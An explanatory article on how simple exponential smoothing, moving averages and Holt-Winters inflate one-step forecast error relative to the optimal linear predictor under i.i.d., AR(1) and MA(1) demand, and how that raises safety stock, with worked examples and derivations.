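# How simple exponential smoothing inflates one-step forecast error and what that does to safety stock

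## Demand forecasts, forecast errors and safety stock

Safety stock is the stock a firm holds above its forecast of demand, in case the forecast turns out too low. In inventory management, the size of this buffer depends on the size of the firm's forecast errors. Many firms forecast hundreds or thousands of items, and use a simple formula for most of them. One of the oldest and most common is simple exponential smoothing (SES), which moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards each new demand figure. For some kinds of demand, SES is as good as any forecast made from the item's own history. But when demand varies at random around a steady mean, SES adds error of its own, so the firm needs more safety stock.

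### One item, restocked every week

Suppose a shop sells one item and restocks it at the end of every week. The order arrives before the next week begins, so it has to cover exactly one week of demand. The shopkeeper forecasts that demand, adds a buffer, and orders enough to bring the stock up to the total. This is called an order-up-to policy with periodic review. According to Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025) in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, Kenneth Arrow and co-authors proved in a 1958 book that such policies are optimal when customers wait for goods that are out of stock. Shoppers often go elsewhere instead, and later researchers built separate models for these lost sales.

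How big should the buffer be? That depends on how far demand tends to stray from the forecast. The *one-step-ahead forecast error* is demand in the next period minus the forecast that the firm made for it at the end of this one, so a positive error means that demand came in above the forecast. Suppose the shopkeeper believes that the item sells about 100 units a week and forecasts 100 every time. Here are six invented weeks:

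| Week | Demand | Forecast | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 100 | +6 | 36 |
| 2 | 91 | 100 | −9 | 81 |
| 3 | 111 | 100 | +11 | 121 |
| 4 | 96 | 100 | −4 | 16 |
| 5 | 109 | 100 | +9 | 81 |
| 6 | 93 | 100 | −7 | 49 |
| Average | 101 | 100 | +1 | 64 |

The average error, or *bias*, is +1, so the forecasts were one unit too low on average. Bias doesn't measure the size of a typical miss, because positive and negative errors cancel. Squaring the errors before averaging them prevents this, and the result, 64 here, is the *mean squared forecast error* (MSFE). Strictly, the MSFE is the long-run average of the squared errors, and six weeks give only a rough estimate of it. Its square root, 8 here, is easier to interpret because it is in units of demand rather than squared units.

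The MSFE of 64 is the sum of the squared bias (1) and the variance of the errors around their average (63). A shopkeeper who notices a steady bias can remove it by adding it to the forecast. The variance is harder to deal with, because a better forecasting rule can reduce it only to a minimum that depends on the demand itself.

### From forecast error to buffer

The order-up-to rule is

S = forecast + z × root MSFE

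where S is the level to which the firm restocks and z is a number that the firm chooses. The second term is the safety stock. With z = 1.645 the shop restocks to 100 + 1.645 × 8, or about 113 units, of which 13 are safety stock.

Many firms get z from a target *service level*, the probability that the stock lasts through the period. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero, demand stays below the forecast plus 1.28 root MSFEs in 90% of periods. For 95% the factor is 1.645, and for 99% it is 2.33. (Some firms instead target the fill rate, the share of demanded units that they supply straight from stock. That needs a different calculation of z.)

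A firm that knows its costs can work out what its service level ought to be. Let b be the cost of being one unit short, and h the cost of having one unit left over at the end of the period. Now imagine raising S by one unit. If demand exceeds S, the extra unit prevents a shortage and saves b. If demand does not exceed S, the unit sits on the shelf and costs h. Adding units pays for as long as

b × P(demand > S) > h × P(demand ≤ S)

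and the best S is the one at which the two sides balance. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this happens where

P(demand ≤ S) = b / (b + h)

If a shortage costs $19 a unit and a leftover costs $1, the right service level is 19/20, or 95%, and z is 1.645. If a shortage costs $9 instead, the service level drops to 90% and z to 1.28. When a leftover costs more than a shortage, as may happen with fresh fish, z is negative and the firm should stock less than it expects to sell.

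However a firm chooses z, its safety stock is proportional to the root MSFE. If the MSFE doubles from 64 to 128, the root rises from 8 to 11.3 and the safety stock rises by 41%. Raising the service level from 95% to 99% with the same forecast also takes about 41% more safety stock. For small differences, the percentage change in safety stock is about half the percentage change in MSFE, so a forecasting method with a 10% larger MSFE needs about 5% more safety stock.

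Many firms are less careful than this. Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Business forecasting methods*, surveyed 370 managers in 2020 and 2021. Among organizations that used statistical or machine-learning forecasts at least sometimes, more than 90% reported that they monitored accuracy, but barely half passed margins of error on to the people who use the forecasts. About a quarter never converted their accuracy figures into margins of error. Firms in that quarter may still hold safety stock, but they have no direct way to tell whether they hold the right amount.

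### Simple exponential smoothing

The shopkeeper above had a fixed idea of average demand. Most firms have no such figure for most of their items, and they suspect that the average shifts over time anyway. SES gives them a running estimate:

new forecast = α × latest demand + (1 − α) × old forecast

The smoothing constant α is a weight between 0 and 1. Rearranging the equation gives a form that is easier to work with by hand:

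new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest demand − old forecast)

The term in brackets is the latest forecast error, so SES adjusts the forecast by a fraction α of that error. The forecast equals the latest demand when α = 1 and never changes when α = 0.

Take the same six weeks, start from a forecast of 100, and set α = 0.2. Demand in week 1 is 106, an error of +6. A fifth of that is 1.2, so the forecast for week 2 is 101.2. Demand in week 2 is 91, an error of −10.2, and the forecast comes down by 2.04 to about 99.2. Continuing in this way gives:

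| Week | Demand | SES forecast | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 100.0 | +6.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 91 | 101.2 | −10.2 | 104.0 |
| 3 | 111 | 99.2 | +11.8 | 140.2 |
| 4 | 96 | 101.5 | −5.5 | 30.6 |
| 5 | 109 | 100.4 | +8.6 | 73.6 |
| 6 | 93 | 102.1 | −9.1 | 83.5 |
| Average | 101 | 100.7 | +0.3 | 78.0 |

SES has a smaller bias than the constant forecast, 0.3 against 1, because its forecast drifted up towards the true average of the six weeks. But its MSFE is 78 against 64, and its root MSFE is 8.83 against 8, so at a 95% service level the shop would need 14.5 units of safety stock instead of 13.2. The table shows that SES has larger errors because its forecast went up after every high week, and the next week was low.

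These six weeks of demand are made up, and they zigzag in a way that favors the constant forecast, so they don't show how SES performs in general. The mechanism is still real. SES adds a fifth of each forecast error to the next forecast, whether or not that error is related to the next period's demand.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

SES began as a way to aim depth charges. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces it to Robert G. Brown, a US Navy analyst whose job in 1944 was tracking submarines. Brown's model ran on a mechanical computing device and smoothed a continuous signal to estimate the target's velocity. In the early 1950s he adapted the method to period-by-period data and used it to forecast demand for spare parts in Navy inventory systems. The Navy adopted it throughout those systems during the 1950s because it saved data storage. A twelve-month moving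 average requires the last twelve demand figures for every part, whereas SES requires only the last forecast and the newest figure. Brown's first book on the subject, *Statistical Forecasting for Inventory Control*, came out in 1959.

Charles Holt, supported by the Office of Naval Research, worked independently of Brown in the same decade and developed a similar method for data with a trend and a quite different one for seasonal data. Holt's 1957 memorandum was not published until 2004, but Peter Winters tested the methods on real data in 1960, and forecasters have called them Holt-Winters ever since.

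SES is still widely used, although storage stopped being a reason to prefer it long ago. In *Supply Chain Forecasting*, Weller and Crone (2012) asked 200 manufacturers what share of their statistical forecasts came from each method. The exponential smoothing family made up 32.1%, averages and moving averages 28.1%, and naive forecasts, which repeat last period's or last year's figure, 15.4%. ARIMA models, which a forecaster fits to the pattern of each item's past demand, made up 3.5%, and neural networks 1.5%. These shares cover only statistical forecasts; about a quarter of the firms' final forecasts were pure judgment.

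More recent surveys cover broader categories, and their results are hard to reconcile. In the survey by Goodwin and colleagues, only 28% of managers said their firm always used systematic methods, and 44% answered "rarely, if ever". The software vendor Netstock found in its 2025 study of more than 2,400 small and mid-sized firms that 23% used AI-powered forecasting tools. Wilson, in *Exactly How Many Companies are Using AI in Planning?*, an undated podcast episode from the Institute of Business Forecasting, refers to "the other 97%" of companies, which leaves 3%. The two figures probably differ partly because the sources define AI differently, and Netstock sells software to the firms it surveys. The consultancy Gartner (2025) predicted that 70% of large organizations would adopt AI-based demand forecasting by 2030, so even on this optimistic view 30% would still be without it. Paul Goodwin,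 in the practitioners' journal Foresight (2025), found low take-up of newer techniques and judged that spreadsheets still appeared to be the most common forecasting software.

Inertia explains some of this, but there are also decent arguments for simple rules. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, point out that exponential smoothing is robust and less prone than complex methods to overfitting, which means treating the noise in a short history as a pattern. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) adds that a slightly more accurate method may still not be worth using if it is hard to maintain. That depends on what the simpler method's lower accuracy costs, and for an inventory manager much of that cost is safety stock.

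### Demand that depends on its own past

How much accuracy SES loses depends on how demand in one period relates to demand in earlier periods. The standard measure of this is *autocorrelation*, the correlation between a series and the same series a fixed number of periods earlier. At lag 1, it compares each week with the week before. In the shop's six weeks, the deviations from the average of 101 are +5, −10, +10, −5, +8 and −8. The products of neighbouring deviations add up to −304. Dividing that by the sum of the squared deviations, 378, gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.80. Each high week in this period was followed by a low one, which is the worst sort of pattern for SES because it raises its forecast after a high week.

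Three models of demand recur in the theory. All three are *stationary* for the parameter values that matter here, meaning that the mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Many real items do not behave like this, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that retail demand in particular often breaks this assumption, with long runs of zero sales or sudden shifts. SES can be the right method when the average level of demand wanders, but its extra error is easiest to see and calculate when demand is stationary.

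If demand is *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), it has the same distribution in every period, with mean μ and variance σ². Demand in one period is independent of demand in any other, so every autocorrelation is zero. Demand for a mature product with many unconnected customers, such as light bulbs, may be close to i.i.d.

With *AR(1) demand*, short for first-order autoregressive, part of each deviation from the mean carries over to the next period:

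demand − μ = φ × (last demand − μ) + shock

The *shock* is the part of a period's demand that cannot be predicted from earlier demand. The coefficient φ lies between −1 and 1. For example, if weekly demand for cough medicine has a mean of 100, φ is 0.6 and an outbreak raises this week's demand to 120, then expected demand is 112 next week and about 107 the week after, as the outbreak fades. The autocorrelation at lag k is φ to the power k, so here it is 0.6 at lag 1 and 0.36 at lag 2.

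*MA(1) demand*, short for first-order moving average, has a memory of exactly one period:

demand = μ + shock + a × last shock

Stockpiling is a natural example of a first-order moving-average process, which, despite its name, has nothing to do with forecasting by a moving average. If households buy 10 extra packs of washing powder one week for no foreseeable reason, and a is −0.4, they will buy about 4 fewer than usual the next week and the normal amount the week after. The autocorrelation at lag 1 is a/(1 + a²), or about −0.34 here, and it is zero at every longer lag.

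For each of these kinds of demand, the *optimal predictor* is the linear forecast from the item's own past with the smallest MSFE. The *inflation* of SES is its MSFE divided by that minimum. It is 1 when SES is as accurate as the optimal predictor and greater than 1 otherwise. Because safety stock is proportional to the root MSFE, using SES instead of the optimal predictor multiplies safety stock by the square root of the inflation. An inflation of 1.21, for example, would mean 10% more safety stock for the same service level. How large is the inflation for different kinds of demand and values of α, and how much extra stock does a firm hold because of it?

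## The best possible one-step forecast

To calculate how much SES inflates forecast error, a firm needs to know the smallest MSFE that any linear forecast could reach. That minimum depends only on the demand, not on α.

A forecast is linear if it is a constant plus a weighted sum of past demand figures. The optimal predictor may use any weights and as long a history as it needs, but it uses only the item's own past demand. A forecast that also uses other information, such as the weather, might therefore beat it.

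### Demand as a weighted sum of shocks

Suppose the shopkeeper has the best linear forecast for every week. The error of that forecast is the week's shock, and it is uncorrelated with past demand. If it tended to be positive after high-demand weeks, for example, the shopkeeper could reduce the errors by raising the forecast after those weeks, so the forecast would not have been the best one. Earlier shocks are calculated from past demand, so shocks in different weeks are also uncorrelated with each other.

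The statistician Herman Wold proved that these shocks, suitably weighted, add up to demand again:

demand = μ + shock + w₁ × last shock + w₂ × the shock before that + …

The shocks have mean zero and a constant variance, v. The weight w₁ is the share of a shock still present one period later, w₂ the share after two periods, and so on. Krampe, Kreiss and Paparoditis (2017) explain in *Estimated Wold Representation and Spectral Density-Driven Bootstrap for Time Series* that a given series has only one such representation. Bose, Ganesh and Rajagopalan (2026) state the full theorem in *The Shift Operator Calculus for Stationary Time Series Analysis*. It has an extra term for anything a forecaster could predict perfectly from the past, such as an exactly regular cycle, but demand models usually leave that term out.

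At the end of a week, the shopkeeper knows every shock so far. The only unknown part of next week's demand is the next shock, which is zero on average, so the best thing to do is to leave it out:

optimal forecast = μ + w₁ × latest shock + w₂ × the shock before that + …

The error of this forecast is the next shock alone, and its MSFE is v. Because the shocks are uncorrelated, their variances add up, which gives a formula that Marchena (2010) uses in *Measuring and implementing the bullwhip effect under a generalized demand process*:

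demand variance = v × (1 + w₁² + w₂² + …)

So the optimal MSFE is never larger than the variance of demand, and it equals that variance only when all the weights are zero.

### What any other forecast costs

Now take some other linear rule, such as SES. Its error is the next shock plus the gap between the two forecasts:

rule's error = next shock + (optimal forecast − rule's forecast)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squared shock, the squared gap, and twice the product of shock and gap. The gap is a constant plus a weighted sum of past demand, and the next shock is uncorrelated with past demand, so the product averages out to zero. That leaves

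rule's MSFE = v + mean squared gap

A squared gap can't be negative, so no linear rule has an MSFE below v. If the rule has the right mean, its forecast is also μ plus a weighted sum of past shocks, and the mean squared gap is v times the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the optimal ones. *Linear Prediction of Long-Range Dependent Time Series* uses this form of the calculation.

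The shop's six invented weeks show why the average has to run over a long period. If demand were i.i.d. around 100, the constant forecast of 100 would be optimal. Its MSFE was 64, against 78 for SES. Of that difference of 14, only about 1.5 is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The other 12.5 comes from the product term, which is large because of the zigzag. Over a long run of i.i.d. demand, that term would average out to zero, and the MSFE of SES would be much closer to the optimum than it was in those six weeks.

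The gap also changes from week to week, which affects service. Hsieh, Giloni and Hurvich (2016), in *Impact of Exponential Smoothing on Inventory Costs in Supply Chains*, simulated 1,000 histories of AR(1) demand for a retailer that forecast with SES and aimed for 90% service. Given each history, the retailer's chance of meeting demand was above 90% for some and below it for others. A buffer based on the rule's own MSFE gives the right service level on average, but it is too small when the rule's forecast is well below the optimal one and too large when it is well above.

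### The optimal predictor for three kinds of demand

With i.i.d. demand, a shock in one period has no effect on later demand, so all the weights are zero. The optimal forecast is the mean μ, and the MSFE is the demand variance σ².

With AR(1) demand, a shock of 10 adds 10φ to demand one period later and 10φ² the period after that. The weights are φ, φ², φ³ and so on, and

demand variance = v × (1 + φ² + φ⁴ + …) = v / (1 − φ²)

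The optimal MSFE is therefore (1 − φ²) × demand variance. The shopkeeper doesn't need to list the old shocks in order to forecast, since their combined effect is already in the latest demand figure:

optimal forecast = μ + φ × (latest demand − μ)

The cough medicine has a mean weekly demand of 100 and φ = 0.6. If the variance of weekly demand is 100, the optimal MSFE is 0.64 × 100 = 64. A shop that forecasts 100 every week has an MSFE of 100. The difference is the mean square of the gap between the two forecasts. That gap is 0.6 times the latest deviation from the mean, so its mean square is 0.36 × 100 = 36. At a 95% service level, the constant forecast needs 16.5 units of safety stock and the optimal one needs 13.2.

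With MA(1) demand, the optimal forecast is μ + a × latest shock, and the MSFE is the demand variance divided by 1 + a². For the washing powder, with a = −0.4, that is 86% of the demand variance. But here the shopkeeper needs the latest shock itself, and the sales figures don't list it. Rearranging the model gives a way to calculate it:

shock = (demand − μ) − a × last shock

This requires last week's shock, which requires the one before, and so on back to the first week, for which the shopkeeper has to guess. The guess hardly matters. If it is wrong by 10 packs, the next shock is wrong by 4, the one after by 1.6, and after five weeks the error is about 0.1. With a long enough demand history, the shopkeeper can therefore calculate the shocks almost exactly.

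### When past demand does not reveal the shocks

Suppose a shop sells a new snack. Every customer buys one pack to try it, returns for two packs the following week, and then loses interest. The number of new customers varies independently from week to week, with a mean of 25 and a variance of 25. On average the shop sells 75 packs a week, and

sales − 75 = e + 2 × last e

where e is the number of new customers minus 25. This is an MA(1) model with a = 2. If the shop knew how many of this week's customers were new, it would know next week's repeat purchases exactly, and its MSFE would be 25, the variance of e. But suppose that its records show only packs.

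The calculation that worked for washing powder now fails because any error in the first guess doubles each week. If the first guess is wrong by 1, the value of e is wrong by 1,024 after ten weeks. A wrong guess eventually produces absurd numbers of customers, so the shop can rule it out and calculate from later sales how many new customers it had several weeks ago. But the forecast needs this week's number, which the shop can't work out yet.

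What is the smallest MSFE, then? For any linear forecast, the MSFE depends only on the mean, the variance and the autocorrelations of demand. If two models agree on all of these, they must have the same optimal MSFE. The variance of sales is 25 × (1 + 2²) = 125, and the covariance between one week and the next is 2 × 25 = 50. An MA(1) model with coefficient a and shock variance v matches both if

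v × (1 + a²) = 125 and v × a = 50

These equations have two solutions, the original model with a = 2 and v = 25 and a second model with a = ½ and v = 100. In the second model, an error in the first guess halves every week, so the shocks can be recovered from past sales and the optimal MSFE is 100. The shop's lowest possible MSFE must also be 100, which is four times the variance of e.

The optimal forecast adds half of the latest deviation to 75, subtracts a quarter of the one before, adds an eighth of the one before that, and so on. Krampe and colleagues derive the weights for any coefficient above 1. The MSFE of 100 has two parts. Past sales explain a quarter of the variance of the latest e, which leaves 18.75 unexplained. Next week's sales contain twice this e, so it contributes 4 × 18.75 = 75 to the MSFE, and next week's new customers contribute the other 25.

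Forecasting 75 packs every week gives an MSFE of 125, so using the sales history helps a little. Counting new customers would help far more, cutting the root MSFE from 10 to 5 and halving the safety stock.

Demand is *invertible* with respect to a series of shocks if a forecaster can recover the present and past shocks by linear operations on present and past demand. Giloni, Hurvich and Seshadri (2009) define it this way in *Forecasting and Information Sharing in Supply Chains Under Quasi-ARMA Demand*, where the main example is a supplier who sees a retailer's orders but not the retailer's sales. Snack sales are not invertible with respect to e, but they are invertible with respect to the shocks of the second model, which are those in the Wold representation. For an MA(1) model, the condition for invertibility is that a lies between −1 and 1. When it doesn't, the optimal MSFE is a² times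 the variance of the original shocks.

Textbooks disagree about the borderline cases, a = 1 and a = −1. One definition that Bose and colleagues compare excludes them because it requires the roots of the model's polynomial to lie strictly outside the unit circle. Another excludes them because the weights on past demand do not have a finite sum. Giloni and colleagues include them because a forecaster with a long enough history can estimate the shocks as closely as desired. This wider definition is the useful one for forecasting, because the MSFE still approaches the shock variance in these cases.

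Ku and Seneta (2014), in *Explicit Form of Coefficients in any MA(2) Process*, show that nearly every model with a memory of two periods has exactly one invertible counterpart with the same variance and autocorrelations, and that statistical software always fits this counterpart, even if a non-invertible process generated the data. They consider it inappropriate to predict from such a fit. This worry seems misplaced for linear forecasts from the item's own history, since the invertible model gives the smallest attainable MSFE. But it would be a mistake to read the fitted shocks as real events, such as the arrival of new customers.

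### Variable demand can be easy to forecast

The variance of demand is a poor guide to how much safety stock an item needs. Caldentey and Xie (2026), in *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces*, give an example in which a platform like Amazon divides the orders for one product between two sellers. Each seller forecasts from its own sales only. The shocks to total demand have variance 1, and the platform knows them, so it can use past shocks to decide who gets which orders. The table shows two ways of dividing the orders, A and B:

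| Seller | Seller's demand minus its mean | Variance | Optimal MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 × shock − 0.2 × last shock − 0.48 × the one before | 0.5204 | 0.36 |
| A2 | 0.5 × shock + 1.0 × last shock + 0.48 × the one before | 1.4804 | 0.36 |
| B1 | 0.2 × shock + 0.85 × last shock | 0.7625 | 0.7225 |
| B2 | 0.8 × shock − 0.35 × last shock | 0.7625 | 0.64 |

Under A, seller A2 has almost three times the variance of A1, yet with optimal forecasts the two need the same safety stock. Sales at A2 move in waves, and about three quarters of their variance is predictable from earlier sales, compared with less than a third at A1. If the sellers ignored these patterns and based their safety stock on the standard deviation of demand, A2 would hold 69% more than A1 and about twice as much as it needed.

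Under B the variances are equal, but B1 needs 6% more safety stock than B2 because its root MSFE is 0.85 instead of 0.8. Most of each shock reaches B1 a period late. Someone who could see the shocks could therefore predict B1's demand very well, but B1's forecaster can't see them.

A1's deviation from its mean is 0.5 times this period's deviation in total demand minus 0.6 times last period's. For A2, the second term is added instead of subtracted. Because the larger coefficient is on last period's shock, neither stream is invertible with respect to the market's shocks. As with the snack, the optimal MSFE is the square of the larger coefficient, 0.6² = 0.36, not 0.5² = 0.25. The same reasoning gives 0.85² for B1. For B2, the larger coefficient is on the current shock, so its demand is invertible and its MSFE is 0.8².

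### Forecasts that are not linear, and forecasts with estimated parameters

The best forecast, linear or not, is the *conditional mean*, the average of next period's demand given the full demand history. No other forecast from that history has a smaller MSFE, but according to *On Prediction of Moving-Average Processes* (1980), the conditional mean is often impossible to calculate explicitly. When demand is Gaussian, meaning that demand figures from any set of periods have a joint normal distribution, the conditional mean is linear, so it equals the optimal predictor. Giloni and colleagues limit themselves to linear forecasts for this reason. The two are also equal for AR(1) demand with independent shocks, whatever the distribution of the shocks.

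They can be very different for non-invertible demand. Suppose the snack shop gets either 20 or 30 new customers each week, with equal probability, which again gives a mean of 25 and a variance of 25. Sales are then 60 packs if 20 new customers follow 20 the week before, 70 if 30 follow 20, 80 if 20 follow 30, and 90 if 30 follow 30. One week's sales figure therefore identifies the latest number of new customers, and the MSFE of the conditional mean is 25. The best linear forecast still has an MSFE of 100, because its weights depend only on the variance and autocorrelations, which haven't changed.

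Kanter (1979) proved in *Lower Bounds for Nonlinear Prediction Error in Moving Average Processes* that, for moving-average processes built from independent shocks, the improvement from non-linear forecasting has a limit that depends only on the distribution of the shocks. SES, moving averages and Holt-Winters are all linear, so the best linear forecast is the natural standard for them. For some items, though, a non-linear forecast from the same sales history could have a smaller error.

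In another respect the standard is too strict. The optimal predictor uses the true values of μ, φ and a, which a real firm has to estimate. The estimates are never exactly right, so a fitted model's forecasts also differ from the optimal ones. Marchena notes that moving averages and exponential smoothing may perform better than the theoretically optimal method when a firm does not know the structure of its demand well, because they are more flexible.

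## Exponential smoothing, moving averages and Holt-Winters as weighted sums of past demand

If demand is i.i.d., the optimal forecast is its mean, but no firm knows the mean exactly. Simple forecasting rules estimate it from past demand, as a weighted sum:

forecast = c₀ × latest demand + c₁ × the demand before that + c₂ × the one before that + …

The rules below differ in their weights, but the weights in each rule add up to 1. A constant demand of 100 therefore gives a forecast of 100, and with i.i.d. demand the forecast is right on average.

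The next demand figure is independent of all the figures in the forecast, so the variance of the error is the variance of that figure plus the variance of the forecast. The first is σ². In the second, a past demand with weight c contributes c²σ². Therefore

MSFE = σ² × (1 + c₀² + c₁² + c₂² + …)

The optimal MSFE is σ², so the bracket is the factor by which a rule inflates it. For i.i.d. demand, the sum of a rule's squared weights gives the error it adds, as a fraction of σ².

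### Equal weights, a single weight and geometric weights

An M-period *moving average* puts a weight of 1/M on each of the last M demands. The squared weights add up to M × 1/M² = 1/M, so the inflation is 1 + 1/M. For a 4-week average it is 1.25, and for a 52-week average it is 1.02.

Equal weights have the smallest sum of squares of any M weights that add up to 1. If the mean really is constant, a firm should therefore average its whole history, and the inflation factor approaches 1 as that history grows. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, explain that firms discard old data because the mean usually stays constant only for a limited time, and nobody knows when it last changed. Svetunkov and Petropoulos (2017), in *Old dog, new tricks*, give the demand model that matches a moving average exactly, in which next period's demand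 is the average of the last M periods plus a shock. Such demand is not stationary, because every shock permanently shifts its level.

The naive forecast, which repeats the latest demand figure, is a moving average with M = 1, so its inflation is 2. It makes sense if every change in demand is permanent. With i.i.d. demand no change is permanent, and the forecast varies as much as the demand it predicts.

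SES uses all past demand, because the old forecast in its updating formula is itself α × the demand before that + (1 − α) × an older forecast. Repeating the substitution, as Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, did, gives the weights α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on. With α = 0.2 they are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.102 and so on, each a fifth smaller than the last. Their squares form a geometric series:

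α² × (1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …) = α² / (1 − (1 − α)²) = α / (2 − α)

For i.i.d. demand, the long-run MSFE of SES is 1 + α/(2 − α) = 2/(2 − α) times that of the constant forecast. This ratio is 1.05 for α = 0.1, 1.11 for α = 0.2, 1.18 for α = 0.3 and 1.33 for α = 0.5. Over the shop's six weeks of zigzagging demand, the MSFE of SES was 22% above that of the constant forecast, about twice the long-run figure of 11% for α = 0.2.

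SES suits an item whose demand has no seasonality or steady trend but whose mean may drift. Winters recommends a small smoothing constant if the mean changes slowly and a large one if it changes quickly, though not so large that the forecast picks up too much random variation.

The formula also assumes a long history. SES starts from an initial forecast, which still has a weight of (1 − α)ᴺ after N periods. Suppose a firm uses the first month's demand as its initial forecast and then smooths for twelve months. With α = 0.2, the short-history formula from Prak and colleagues gives an inflation of 1.12, close to the long-run figure. With α = 0.05, it gives 1.31, compared with a long-run figure of 1.03, because the first month still has more than half of the weight in the forecast. A low smoothing constant therefore needs either a long history or a better starting value.

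### Which moving average matches which α

SES and a moving average have the same MSFE for i.i.d. demand when α/(2 − α) = 1/M, which means

M = (2 − α)/α, or equivalently α = 2/(M + 1)

So α = 0.2 corresponds to a 9-week moving average, α = 0.1 to a 19-week one, and α of about 0.15 to a 12-month one. Prak and colleagues note that, under this condition, the data in both forecasts also have the same average age. For α = 0.2 and M = 9, that age is four weeks, counting the latest week as zero.

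The two rules still respond differently when demand changes. If mean demand jumps to a new level, SES with α = 0.2 covers 49% of the distance within three weeks, compared with 33% for the 9-week average. After nine weeks the moving average has reached the new level, and SES has 13% of the distance left.

Svetunkov and Petropoulos quote another conversion, which pairs a 9-week average with an α of about 0.175 and comes from a model in which the level of demand changes randomly over time. They point out that it is only approximate, since it gives α = 0.87 for M = 1, where both methods should reduce to the naive forecast.

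### Estimating a trend that is not there

SES lags behind when demand grows steadily. If demand rises by 1 unit a week and α = 0.2, the data in the forecast are on average five weeks older than the week it is for, so the forecast is 5 units too low. Winters observed that many products have a marked trend, particularly when they are new or a competitor has just appeared. Holt's method deals with this by keeping two running estimates, a level and a trend:

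level = α × latest demand + (1 − α) × (old level + old trend)

trend = β × (level − old level) + (1 − β) × old trend

forecast = level + trend

The trend constant β, like α, lies between 0 and 1. The first equation adds α times the latest forecast error to the old forecast to get the new level. The second adds αβ times the same error to the old trend. The trend gain is b = αβ (b no longer stands for the cost of a shortage here).

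With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, so that b = αβ = 0.02, the weights in Holt's linear method start at 0.22, 0.192, 0.165 and 0.141. The fifteenth is negative, and so are many after it. The latest fourteen add up to about 1.22 and all the older ones to −0.22. Some weights must be negative because projecting a straight line one period ahead requires the data to have a weighted average age of −1. The latest observation has age 0 and the rest are older, so positive weights can't produce a negative average.

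Adding up the squares of these weights directly is awkward, but there is a shortcut. Measure demand as a deviation from its mean, in units of σ, so that its variance is 1. Let F be the forecast, T the trend estimate included in it, and e the error, which is demand minus F. The updating equations become

new T = T + b × e

new F = F + T + (α + b) × e

Let V be the variance of F and C the covariance of F and T. New demand is independent of both, so the average of e² is 1 + V, the average of e × F is −V, and the average of e × T is −C.

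In the long run the averages of T², F × T and F² don't change from one period to the next. Squaring the first updating equation and cancelling the unchanged average of T² leaves

2C = b(1 + V)

The equations for F × T and F² both contain the variance of T. Eliminating it gives

(2α + b)V = (2 − α)C + α(α + b)(1 + V)

Substituting for C and solving for V, we get

inflation = 1 + V = 1 + (2α² + αb + 2b) / (α(4 − 2α − b))

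With α = 0.2 and b = 0.02, the numerator is 0.124 and the denominator is 0.716, so the inflation is 1 + 0.124/0.716 = 1.173, compared with 1.111 for SES with the same α. When b = 0, the formula reduces to that of SES.

*Error Analysis for Winters' Additive Seasonal Forecasting System* (McKenzie, 1984) gives an equivalent expression. Engineers who track moving targets have published one too, because a standard filter for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements uses the same equations. *Fixed-Gain, Two-Stage Estimators for Tracking Maneuvering Targets* (Blair, 1992) gives separate formulas for the variance of the position, the variance of the velocity and their covariance. For demand, position corresponds to the level and velocity to the trend. With the constants above, the trend estimate has a variance of only 0.001σ², so for an item with σ = 10 it typically strays from zero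 by a third of a unit a week. But the method adds the trend to the level every period, and the accumulated errors raise the variance of the level from 0.111σ² to 0.151σ². The covariance between level and trend accounts for most of the remaining extra error.

The formula also rearranges to something easier to remember:

1 / inflation = 1 − α/2 − b/(2α + b)

The first deduction comes from estimating the level and the second from estimating the trend. The second increases quickly with β. With α = 0.2, the inflation is 1.30 for β = 0.3 and 1.43 for β = 0.5.

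High trend constants also make the forecast oscillate, so that after a change in demand it overshoots and swings back. *Response-Variance Tradeoffs in Adaptive Forecasting* shows that the values forecasters commonly use have this effect. Even α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 cause oscillation, though the swings are long and mild. According to *Dynamics of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms*, Brown's double exponential smoothing, which McKenzie treats as a special case of Holt's method, ties β to α to give the quickest response without overshoot. At α = 0.2, β is about 0.056 and the inflation is 1.146, so even this version has a larger error than SES when there is no trend.

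Suppose demand is a straight line plus independent noise with variance σ². Holt's method then has a lower MSFE than SES with α = 0.2 if the trend exceeds about 5% of σ per week. Holt's method follows the line without lagging, and its MSFE is 1.173σ². The MSFE of SES is 1.111σ² plus the square of its lag, which is 25 times the squared weekly trend. For an item with σ = 10, the threshold is half a unit a week, which changes weekly demand by 26 units over a year. That is a lot for a mature product that sells 100 a week but very little for a successful new one.

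### Estimating a season that is not there

Holt-Winters adds seasonal indices, one for each month if the data are monthly. In the version Winters published, the indices are ratios. The forecaster divides demand by the index for its month before smoothing it, and multiplies the forecast by the index for the coming month. This forecast is not a weighted sum of past demand. McKenzie sees little hope of a useful formula for its error and recommends approximation and simulation. In the additive version, the indices are amounts to add or subtract, so the forecast is a weighted sum of past demand.

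A cruder rule forecasts next March from past Marches only. SES applied to the Marches puts a weight of δ on last March, δ(1 − δ) on the one before, and so on. The squared weights add up as before, so for i.i.d. demand the rule inflates the error variance by a factor of 2/(2 − δ). With δ = 0.1 that factor is about 1.05, compared with 1.11 for SES with α = 0.2.

Holt-Winters updates each month's seasonal index only once a year, so the index can stay noisy for years. A firm with three years of monthly data has only three Marches. Averaging them inflates the variance of the forecast error by a factor of 1 + 1/3, or 1.33, whereas averaging all 36 months gives 1.03. If the firm starts with the average of two Marches and then smooths with δ = 0.1, the inflation is 1.5 at first and still 1.29 after three more years. With the same δ, one unusual March still has about half of its original effect on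 the March forecast seven years later. *Dynamics of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms* questions the use of exponential smoothing for seasonal indices for this reason.

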